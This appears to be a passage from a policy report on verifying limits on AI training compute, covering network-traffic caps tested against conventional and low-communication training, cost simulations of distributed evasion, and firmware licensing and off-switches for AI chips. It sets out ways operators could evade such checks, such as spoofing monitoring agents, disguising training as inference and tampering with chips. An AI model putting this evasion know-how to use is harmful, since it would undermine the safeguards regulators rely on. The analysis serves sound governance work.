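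O'Gara and colleagues also suggest publishing the design of the mechanism, so that owners can confirm that it collects nothing else. Publishing a classifier's design would make it less secure, because Rahman and Tajdari's most successful disguises came from studying the classifier. One compromise would be to publish the code that collects and sends the readings but have the verifier keep the classifier secret, though the readings would then have to leave the chip.

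False alarms also threaten privacy. An operator may have to show an inspector its code, customer records or models to prove that a flagged job was lawful, which reveals far more than the power reading that prompted the inquiry.

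## Limits on network traffic, tested against ordinary and low-communication training

A verifier can measure how much data crosses the links between nodes, rather than infer a chip's work from its power or memory use. An interconnect limit caps that traffic at a level low enough to block large-scale training but not inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype and published their results in July 2026. Ordinary training exceeded their proposed limit by a factor of two to three thousand. But newer training methods need far less communication, and some researchers doubt that networking limits will remain useful.

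### The prototype

The test cluster ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and had two nodes with two A100 GPUs each. The GPUs inside a node communicated over PCIe at about 32 gigabytes per second, without NVLink. A single Ethernet link joined the nodes and could carry 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin wrote a small monitoring program, or agent, and ran it on both nodes. It read the counters for bytes and packets passing between nodes and for bytes moving over PCIe inside each node. A central database stored the readings every 15 seconds, and an alerting program compared them with the agreed thresholds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install such software in a couple of person-weeks without changing the code that runs the AI models.

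They proposed two thresholds for traffic between nodes, a rate of 1 megabyte per second and a total of 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly total is stricter for steady traffic, because it averages 0.56 megabytes per second. The per-second threshold could also serve as a hard limit.

In the full procedure, the verifier would supply the software and propose a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes). A prover whose inference needs more could ask for a higher limit but would have to show that it needs one. The prover would then give the verifier a live dashboard or regular reports covering every pair of nodes.

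### Ordinary training and inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a smaller version of Mixtral, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Each run averaged between 2 and 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the nodes. Text inference with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 200,000 times less.

The training method slightly exaggerated this gap. It divided the parameters among all four GPUs, so the nodes had to send each other parameters as well as gradients at every step. Plain data parallelism would have produced about a third less traffic.

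Image generation came closer to the limit. Stable Diffusion XL, generating one large image every two seconds, produced peaks near 700 kilobytes per second, 30 per cent below the limit. An hour at that rate would total 2.5 gigabytes and trigger the hourly alert. Video generation was less of a problem because the GPUs computed for longer between bursts of data.

These thresholds suited four GPUs, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin present them as specific to their models and cluster. Their estimate for 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, 1.4 megabytes per second, already exceeds the proposed limit. A verifier would therefore have to raise the limit for large or busy inference services, and each increase would also let a hidden training run send more data.

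Loading a model also breaks the limit. Llama 2's parameters fill about 140 gigabytes, which would take 39 hours to transfer at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest averaging the traffic over a longer period, exempting infrequent bursts, or sending models through a server that the verifier trusts to check them first. Exempting infrequent bursts looks risky because some training methods communicate that way. Checking the direction of traffic would partly guard against this, since a node loading a model only receives data, while nodes training together both send and receive it.

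### How DiLoCo reduces communication

Ordinary data parallelism is impractical over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek V3's size this way over 60-megabit internet connections would take about 5,000 years. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published an alternative called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which groups of chips train separately and synchronise rarely.

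Each group holds a full copy of the model, and all copies start a round with the same parameters, θ. A group then trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps, known as inner steps, and finishes with parameters θ_r that differ from those of every other group. It subtracts these from the starting parameters to get its total change over the round. The groups average their changes in one all-reduce and apply the result to the shared model:

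θ_new = θ − α × average of (θ − θ_r).

The number α sets the size of this outer step. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the groups' models. The next round starts from θ_new.

Each exchange moves as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange, but with 500 inner steps the groups exchange data only 1/500 as often. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors found that 500 steps caused only a small loss in performance. The loss arises because the groups' models diverge while they train separately, and averaging them can undo some of what they learned.

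Several later methods build on DiLoCo. Streaming DiLoCo synchronises one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting and the traffic is more even. In SparseLoCo, each group of chips sends only its largest changes. Decoupled DiLoCo combines the groups' updates once enough of them have arrived, instead of waiting for every group.

### The DiLoCo test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B again with DiLoCo, letting each node run 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Instead of a steady 2 gigabytes per second, there were long periods without traffic and occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second. Those bursts were still at least 150 times the threshold, and the alerting rule detected them.

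This was an easy test for the detector, because the program made no attempt to hide its exchanges. An operator could spread each one evenly over the time until the next, as Streaming DiLoCo partly does. The average traffic then matters more than the bursts. If S is the size of one update and each training step takes t seconds, the average rate at which a group must send data without slowing down is

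rate = S / (H × t).

A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1, has a 16-bit update of 1.34 terabytes. With ten-second steps and an exchange every 500 steps, each group would have to send 268 megabytes per second, so the proposed limit would still easily expose or block the training. But an 8-billion-parameter model has an update of 16 gigabytes, and its traffic would stay within 1 megabyte per second if each step took 32 seconds. A small group of chips working through large batches of text could well be that slow.

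### What a hard limit would prevent

At 1 megabyte per second, sending one 16-bit update would take 4.4 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15.5 days for one with 671 billion. These times are for two groups, and with many groups in a ring, each would have to send nearly twice as much. Even at 15.5 days per exchange, a developer could synchronise the larger model fewer than six times in 90 days. Keeping the chips busy between synchronisations would take about 134,000 ten-second steps, compared with the 500 steps used in the original DiLoCo paper.

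Compression changes this result considerably. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model trained over the internet with SparseLoCo. For each block of 4,096 values, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, the reduction is

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The participant saves the changes it has not sent and adds most of their value to the next update, so little of the information is lost for good. Compared with 16-bit updates, the reduction is about 73-fold:

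| Model size | 16-bit update | Time to send at 1 MB/s | Compressed update | Time to send at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4.4 hours | 0.2 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| 72 billion | 144 GB | 40 hours | 2 GB | 33 minutes |
| 671 billion | 1.34 TB | 15.5 days | 18 GB | 5.1 hours |

With this compression and 500 steps between exchanges, the 671-billion-parameter model would need to send only 3.7 megabytes per second. That is less than three times the 1.4 megabytes per second estimated for serving a model of the same size on 72 GPUs. Together, the two techniques would remove most of the gap between training and inference traffic, which is about five orders of magnitude without them.

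Nobody appears to have combined them at this scale, though. Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps. At that rate, the larger model would need about 61 megabytes per second. Receiving data is also an obstacle, because each participant in their run downloaded everyone else's update separately. With 126 groups, each would have to receive 2.3 terabytes per exchange, which would take almost 27 days at 1 megabyte per second. A server could combine the updates first, but groups will often select different values, so the combined update would be much larger than a single one. To avoid this, the server would have to compress it again, which would lose some accuracy.

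The Covenant-72B run would have broken the proposed limit. Each participant sent about 2 gigabytes in each 21-minute round, or 1.5 megabytes per second on average. With 20 participants, each also received about 29 megabytes per second.

### Weaknesses of the prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their implementation "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the prover's own machines. They think an average developer could easily falsify its reports. Attestation would make this harder, and so would moving the limit to separate network equipment that the prover cannot reprogram.

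Sampling every 15 seconds could also miss short transfers. The test cluster's Ethernet link could in principle carry a 16-gigabyte update in 1.3 seconds, which fits between two readings. The hourly total would still reveal the transfer if the agent monitored that link. The prototype monitored only the main network card and PCIe, so it would not have recorded data sent through a second card or a management network.

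The test also used small models and only four GPUs, whereas a production service may spread one copy of a model over dozens of GPUs. It did not include scientific simulation or the many short experiments that AI developers run, and either might produce a lot of lawful traffic.

More seriously, Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well. Most of this work is inference. In INTELLECT-2, a run described by Epoch AI, over 800 nodes helped to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and the nodes that generated answers used four times as much computation as those that updated the model. A developer could do all the updating in one pod and use the others only to generate answers. Those pods would send out text and periodically receive new parameters, so their traffic would look like that of a lawful service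 that often reloads its model. A hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would slow the run, because 64 gigabytes of new parameters would take 18 hours to arrive. An exemption for loading models would remove that obstacle unless the verifier checked what the prover was loading.

LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, is also untested. If a developer trained 100 million parameters this way, each exchange would take just over three minutes at the proposed limit, even without compression. Developers mostly use LoRA to adapt existing models, so allowing it might be acceptable under a rule against training new models from scratch, but not under a rule against making models more dangerous.

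### The case that clustering no longer matters

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", an international system for stopping dangerous training runs. The plan includes limits on interconnection and the fixed set. But according to Ansari, the paper calls the usefulness of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable", because developers can now distribute large-scale training with two orders of magnitude less bandwidth. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and thinks frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade.

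Traffic reduced a hundredfold would still exceed a strict limit. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, the reduction would cut traffic from 134 gigabytes per second in each direction to 1.3, which is still over a thousand times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

The objection is much stronger against a looser limit. The example in the 2023 US request allowed a pod of 256 chips to exchange 1 gigabyte per second with the outside. Google DeepMind (2026) has already used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits (0.25 to 0.63 gigabytes) per second. In its tests, models trained this way performed as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones.

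The same limit would also fail to stop the 126 pods in the earlier example of a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. With DiLoCo, they could train for 500 ten-second steps, or 83 minutes, between 44-minute exchanges, instead of needing an exchange after every step. If they sent each update during the next round of training, they would hardly have to wait. The permitted slow link would be fast enough, so they would not need to compromise any chips. But at 1 megabyte per second, the same exchange would take a month.

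Drift between the groups would still make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 126 pods would need about 2.6 times as much computation to produce an equally good model, so the 90-day run would take nearly eight months.

### How large such runs have become

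By late 2026, the largest completed training run over the open internet appears to be Covenant-72B. Two other runs help to put it in context:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 82% |

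Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent but did better on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The result therefore shows that the method works at this size, but not that it can match current leading models.

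The reported communication speed also needs some caution. Lidin and colleagues give an average of 70 seconds per exchange for participants with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second, but uploading 2 gigabytes at that speed would take about 143 seconds. Some participants may have had faster connections than the stated limit.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a different approach, in which no single machine has to hold the whole model. The developers split the model into 16 consecutive stages, each on a separate GPU, and spread the GPUs over five US data centres. Compression cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2 megabytes. Training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of equivalent chips in one place, but the developers stopped after about two days because of the cost. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, processing as many tokens as Covenant-72B was trained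 on would take almost four years. The stages have to communicate continually, over connections with a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, so a traffic limit would hinder this method more than DiLoCo.

Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. 0G, which sells decentralised computing, says its DiLoCoX framework has scaled to 107 billion parameters. However, it describes DiLoCoX as a training system, unlike Covenant-72B, which it describes as a finished model.

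None of these runs is close to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 0.5% of 10^26. If each of its 20 groups provided the minimum, it ran on 160 B200s, fewer chips than the 256 in a single permitted pod. At the speed assumed earlier, one such pod could do the same computation in under two months without any outside communication. Covenant-72B is good evidence about low-communication training, but a limit on cluster size would not have been meant to stop a run that small.

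Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. In late 2025, however, frontier models still used a thousand times as much computation. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Leading companies have little reason to switch while they can build concentrated clusters, and they are still building them. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models.

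This reply applies less well to a state or company that already owns the chips, because Epoch AI was considering volunteers and small firms that pool spare hardware. A government with thousands of legally purchased pods would not need to recruit anyone, and an agreement that banned large clusters would give it a reason to use less efficient methods.

### Rahman's simulation

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers a wealthy developer trying to avoid regulation. The developer hides its chips at many sites, each with an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection and no more computing power than 16 H100s. It can train for up to 740 days. Rahman's simulation estimates the run's efficiency by multiplying factors for infrequent exchanges, compression and drift between copies of the model. It includes a fourth factor if the developer splits the model across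 sites.

Drift usually wastes the most computation. In the runs that Rahman modelled, rare exchanges waste between 2 and 10 per cent and compression about 1 per cent. Overall efficiency fell from 80 per cent with two sites to 37 per cent with 34 and 15 per cent with 625. Even so, Rahman estimates that hardware costing $1.6 million would be enough for 10^24 operations, the ceiling in one proposed international agreement. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take $31 million of hardware, about three times the cost of a conventional cluster, and reaching 10^26 would take $3.8 billion.

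These totals overstate the quality of the resulting models. Sixteen chips have too little memory for a very large model, so the developer must train a smaller one for far longer than is efficient. A well-designed conventional run could match the model from the $3.8 billion run with about 2 × 10^25 operations. A pod of 256 H100s has 16 times as much memory as a site with 16, so an operator who evaded a fixed set would lose less efficiency.

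For traffic limits, the most useful result is how the cost of 10^25 operations depends on the speed of each site's connection:

| Connection speed | In megabytes per second | Number of sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 1.25 | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 megabits per second | 3.75 | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 12.5 | 34 | $31 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 125 | 16 | $13 million |

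The hardware would cost about 90 times as much at close to the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose as at 100 megabits per second, although the more expensive run would also produce a somewhat better model. Tripling the limit from 1.25 to 3.75 megabytes per second (10 to 30 megabits) to accommodate a busy image service would cut the cost of evasion by a factor of more than 20.

The exact figures are uncertain. Rahman derived the main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Better methods could also make low-communication training more efficient. Rahman had to raise the simulator's default compression setting from 16-fold to 150-fold after Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression with little loss.

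### Where limits would still help

Rahman considers bandwidth caps impractical, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin find them promising. The two works deal with different chips. Rahman's developer hides small sites among ordinary internet customers, so a cap would have to cover households too, and a fast connection costs little compared with the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap applies to chips whose location the verifier already knows. It could stop declared pods from joining a larger run, but it would do nothing about undeclared sites.

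Low-communication training is also easier to detect in a declared data centre than at an undeclared site. In Rahman's simulation, a site contributing to a run of over 10^25 operations needs less than 40 megabits (5 megabytes) per second, which is below the average American household's upload speed. The operator can encrypt the data and vary the flow to imitate other uses. In a declared data centre that serves only text, 5 megabytes per second would be five times the proposed limit, even if the operator disguised the traffic.

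Rahman also argues that a fixed set would directly block the communication that DiLoCo depends on, but this is true only if the outside link is slow enough. The 1-gigabyte limit in the US request allows 80 times the speed of the connections in Rahman's main scenario, although the pod would share it among 16 times as many chips.

Low-communication training affects some of the other proposed checks more than others. Each group of chips still goes through the usual training steps, so a classifier based on a chip's power or memory use could still recognise training. Matching chips to a run by the timing of their steps would become harder, because DiLoCo groups wait for one another only at their infrequent exchanges, and Decoupled DiLoCo groups do not always wait even then. A verifier might mistake one forbidden run for 126 permitted jobs.

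Low-communication training methods do not reduce the number of chips that a run needs, and usually increase it. Rahman therefore recommends a register of chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on the total memory of unregistered clusters. The memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25-operation run by about half, and the developer would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. More sites would mean more purchases to trace and more staff who might report the operation.

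If a register covered only new chips, a developer could supplement them with older, untracked ones, because distributed training can mix different kinds of hardware in one run. Rahman expects this problem to last as long as the chips already in use keep working, because the proposed mechanisms cannot be added to most of them unless their firmware already has certain features.

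## Adding a check by firmware update to chips already sold

A chip already in a data centre can gain a new check only if its manufacturer writes the check into firmware and its owner installs it. The most detailed public design for such an update covers offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new signed licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that the update could reach both new and previously sold chips within a year. More than two and a half years later, no chipmaker appears to have released such an update. Offline licensing does not detect clusters, but a cluster check would need many of the same mechanisms, and owners would have the same reasons not to install it.

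### The licence cycle

Petrie worked out the simplest version of the CNAS and RAND licensing proposals that a manufacturer could deploy quickly. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, has a unique number and limits how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

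The chip then works through the following steps:

1. At start-up, the chip verifies its firmware and looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible figure and that the regulator's signature is valid. The licence number must also be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new licence and refuses to compute.
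4. If one passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter falls with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

None of this requires the chips to be connected to the internet. The owner of an isolated data centre could collect its chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator and load the licences the regulator sent back.

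Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they roughly measure how long a chip has been in use, which is easy to write into a rule. Clock cycles do not show what the chip is doing, and the firmware does not have to work that out, so Petrie expects it to be simpler than Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, which had to recognise a particular kind of work.

A chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it loses power, so an owner would want spare licences. But an owner with many spares could keep running its chips long after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that, before sending more licences, regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its earlier ones.

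### What the chip must already have

The design depends on three hardware security features. Firmware verification, the basis of secure boot, stops the owner from running their own version without the check. Rollback protection stops the chip from returning to an older signed version. The chip stores a minimum version number, or ratchet, which can only rise, and rejects any firmware below it. Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power and is hard for the owner to alter. It holds the chip's identity and the highest licence number used. Without this memory, an owner could use the same licence repeatedly or share one among thousands of chips.

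Public evidence that the H100 has these features comes mainly from Nvidia's product brief for one version, the H100 NVL. According to the passage Petrie quotes, a security device authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start and provides rollback protection. Petrie infers that the product must also have secure permanent memory, because it needs to store the minimum firmware version. The inference is reasonable, but it does not establish that enough of this memory is free, or that new firmware could write to it as often as licensing requires.

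Chips may have too little spare memory of this kind. It may consist of fuses that can each be burned only once, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds might be unused. If each licence burned one fuse, weekly licences over five years would need about 260 fuses. A chip with only 50 spare fuses would need licences that lasted more than five weeks, which would delay any shutdown by the regulator. Each restart would also waste the unused part of a licence.

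A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number each time it started and ask the regulator to sign a licence for that number. An old licence would not match the new number, so the chip would not need to remember which licences it had used. However, the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart, which is awkward for an isolated site and risky during a network failure.

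Petrie thought engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. These estimates cover only the engineering work, and they are rough because chipmakers do not publish the details needed to make them more precise. The one-year estimate for deployment also assumes that a manufacturer wants to release the update and that owners accept it.

### From a licence to a limit on clusters

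A licence check needs information only about the chip it runs on, but a cluster check could reuse much of the same design. Firmware verification and rollback protection would keep the check in place, and a signed file could contain a cap on cluster size or a list of permitted partners instead of an allowance of cycles. If a chip detected a violation, the routine that halts the chip could close its fast links instead. Regulators could keep the same application process, and Petrie expects that a later firmware update could add more detailed controls.

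The part of the check that deals with other chips would be new. A clock-cycle meter gives the same reading whether a chip is working alone or as one of 100,000. To enforce a fixed set or an adjustable cap, each chip would have to verify its partners, compare membership lists with them and reject data from outside the group. Firmware can do this only if the hardware allows it. Because the H100 does not encrypt NVLink traffic, an update might have to rely on occasional identity challenges, which are less secure. Hosts, network cards and switches would need updates too, often from other companies.

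A cluster check would also be harder to introduce gradually than licensing. A licensed chip can work beside an unlicensed one, so an owner could install licensing on a few machines at a time. If chips with the cluster check could not exchange data with chips that lacked it, a half-updated cluster would split in two, and the owner might have to shut down the whole system to update it. If they could exchange data with old chips for a transitional period, an operator could use the old chips to pass data between groups of updated chips that each obeyed the cap.

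Licensing limits clusters indirectly, because a cluster cannot contain more working chips than the regulator has licensed, apart from chips outside the scheme. An owner with licences for 256 chips cannot train on 1,000. The limit is crude, since a company that received licences for 10,000 chips to run inference could also join them all for training. But the regulator would learn from the applications how many chips each owner claimed to run, which would provide much of the register that other mechanisms depend on.

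### Why delivery is harder than design

For most owners, the update would have no benefit and one large drawback, because somebody else could then stop their chips. They could decline to install it. Firmware verification would not prevent this, since the older firmware is also genuine. Rollback protection would not prevent it either, because somebody has to raise the minimum version, normally as part of an update. A chip whose owner installs nothing keeps its old minimum version and continues to run.

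An owner might also install the new firmware without raising the ratchet, pass an inspection and then go back to the old version. Petrie therefore wants the chip to attest to the minimum version it will accept as well as the version it is running. If the current attestation report does not include that minimum, the manufacturer would have to add it.

If version 10 of the licensing firmware has a flaw that version 11 corrects, a chip whose ratchet stands at 10 can still run the flawed version for as long as the hardware lasts. But the regulator could refuse to renew licences for chips that had not moved to version 11. The security module that CNAS proposes for future chips would block a chip from operating at all without up-to-date firmware. The first update is the hardest to deliver because later ones can rely on the control it creates.

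A data centre with no outside connection never receives automatic updates, so someone has to carry each update in. Operators isolate machines for good reasons, such as protecting military work or commercial secrets, so a regulator could not treat a lack of contact from such a site as evidence of evasion.

Smuggled chips are even harder to update, because their holders won't cooperate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, a plausible price for a data-centre GPU, that would be 100,000 chips. Petrie argues that licensing would make smuggled chips useless once their licences ran out, unless the holder kept sending the regulator false applications. This argument is persuasive for chips that leave the factory with the licensing firmware, but it fails for chips smuggled before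 the update existed, because their holders will never install it.

### What could make owners install it

A manufacturer could make new drivers and software libraries require the new firmware. An owner who refused the update would lose little at first but more each year, as newer versions gained bug fixes, security patches and support for new kinds of model. Cloud companies would be under the most pressure to update, because their customers expect current software. A government laboratory with good engineers could probably train models on the old software for years. The manufacturer would also risk annoying lawful customers who could buy from a competitor next time.

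Petrie also suggests making the warranty conditional on installing the update. If 5 per cent of accelerators failed each year, an owner of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each who lost the warranty would have to replace 500 of them a year at a cost of $15 million, which is enough to influence a commercial operator. However, this incentive ends when the warranty expires, which is also when chips are old enough to be resold cheaply. Someone with smuggled chips is also unlikely to ask the manufacturer for repairs.

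Putting owners' future purchases at risk may be a more effective way to get them to install the update. Petrie proposes that owners who refuse it could lose their "presumption of approval", the status under which US officials normally grant an export licence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, as a condition of doing business with it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that providers in that region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

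The condition seems likely to work on companies that want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would install the tool if this helped customers get approval for GPUs. But Fleet Intelligence only monitors chips, and customers may object much more to firmware that can switch chips off. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably well under 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the new requirement will also test how far a contract can extend coverage.

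A law could reach many more chips, at least in the United States. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, so if those five companies installed an update, most of the existing stock would have it. Export authorities worry more about other owners, but a treaty that limited training everywhere would have to cover these five.

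No single manufacturer could write the update for all these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and each company would need to write its own version. Google and Amazon also run large numbers of the chips they design, so they would write a restriction on themselves and then decide whether to install it. Huawei would have no reason to enforce an American rule.

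Installing the firmware before sale avoids most of these difficulties. The factory loads the new version and raises the ratchet, so the buyer never has a chip that accepts the old version. A manufacturer can do this with a model already in production, without waiting for a new chip design. CNAS suggested using early versions on exports to countries where chips are often diverted, as an extra precaution on sales that officials already planned to allow. Petrie thinks chipmakers might agree to more if governments let them sell licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy any.

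Manufacturers have an interest in keeping costs low and customers undisturbed, so Petrie recommends checking the firmware's security through outside auditors, independent teams that try to break the system, and rewards for anyone who privately reports a flaw. A regulator should also decide who receives licences, because a manufacturer might hesitate to refuse a customer. The manufacturer could still deliver the licences through its existing servers.

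### Physical tampering

Petrie's firmware design adds no physical protection. Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to tamper with the meter, the memory that records used licences or the mechanism that halts the chip. Firmware can compare several clocks and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree, which makes such tampering harder but does not prevent it.

Petrie relies mainly on the difficulty of repeating a delicate physical attack on thousands of chips. An attacker can accept ruining many chips while learning, so the defence depends on how much work the finished method takes per chip. At Rohlf's illustrative figure of one working day per chip, 100,000 chips would take one person about 400 years, or a team of 200 about two years. A state could manage that, though it would be slow and hard to keep secret. If the method took an hour per chip, the same team would finish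 in about three months. Nobody has published a measurement of how long the attack would take on an H100. An attacker who found a flaw in the firmware, or stole the key that signs licences, would not need to open any chips.

Inspections would help where owners permit them. CNAS recommends that chipmakers next make devices tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open or alter them leaves a lasting mark. Ansari argues this is the right standard for a treaty, and compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites, which aim to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible. But a firmware update cannot add a seal or an enclosure. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to look for damage on hardware not designed to show it, or fit seals to the servers and accept that earlier tampering might go unnoticed.

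### Off-switches built into new chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a much more robust form of licensing for future chips. It uses the thousands of small metering circuits, called security blocks, that Ansari describes. Each block checks licences independently and controls a function the chip needs. One block might perform additions, and another might send data left or right according to the first digit of an address. If a block's allowance runs out, its function stops and the chip's results become useless.

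When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and generates a random number. The owner sends these numbers to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for each one. Before raising its allowance, each block verifies the signature on its licence with a public key built permanently into its circuitry. Since each licence is valid only for a fresh random number, the owner cannot stockpile licences to use after a restart. The main version of the design also keeps no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract.

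With firmware licensing, an attacker may need to defeat only one check per chip. In Petrie's design, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. The transistors that check the licence would sit next to those that do the useful work, and on advanced chips both are too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none, so that a single mathematical or engineering flaw would not unlock every block.

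Having many blocks offers no protection if somebody steals the signing key, because the thief could then issue valid licences to all of them. The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it on chips already made. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign. Another weakness, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are spread across the surface of the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

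Lawful owners would also face some risk. A fault in the blocks could stop a chip that has a valid licence, and a restart during a network failure would leave it idle until somebody delivered new licences by another route. Petrie estimates that the chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each renewal. This might worry operators of isolated data centres, because an outsider could not easily tell whether those bytes were random.

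Like the firmware version, this design licenses each chip regardless of which other chips it is connected to. But Petrie lists message passing as one of the functions that a block could control, so a designer might be able to license the fast links separately. A chip could then work alone without a licence but would need one to join a group. The blocks would still not detect how many chips were connected through the link. They would make a rule about group membership harder to remove, but the chip would need another mechanism to apply the rule.

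Mechanisms that need new silicon can't help chips already sold. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop well-protected mechanisms, and Ansari reports an estimate of a further four years before enough chips had them. Petrie's earlier paper recommends using firmware in the meantime. The firmware licences could have the same format as those for later hardware, so regulators could set up the legal and administrative process once and keep it when better chips arrived.

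### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

A common argument is that old chips matter little because they soon become a small part of the total. Whether they do depends on the size of the installed stock and how fast it grows. Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, which are each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million. Capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which would bring the total to about 39 million.

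*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large sites represent 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a similar worldwide total, about 44 million in July 2026. The calculation is approximate because some of the sites are still under construction. Forty million is a reasonable round number for the end of 2026.

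Suppose that every new chip had a check from now on, that no old chip received one and that no chips retired. If capacity multiplied by g each year, the share without the check after t years would be

old share = 1 / g^t.

Epoch AI's estimates of past growth give a range for g:

| Annual growth in capacity | Period with that growth | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
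| 2.6-fold | Latest year | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3-fold | 2025 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 3.3-fold | Average since 2022 | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The average comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI. If capacity tripled every year, chips already sold would make up a third of it after one year and a ninth after two. Growth now seems a little slower, so their share would fall more slowly.

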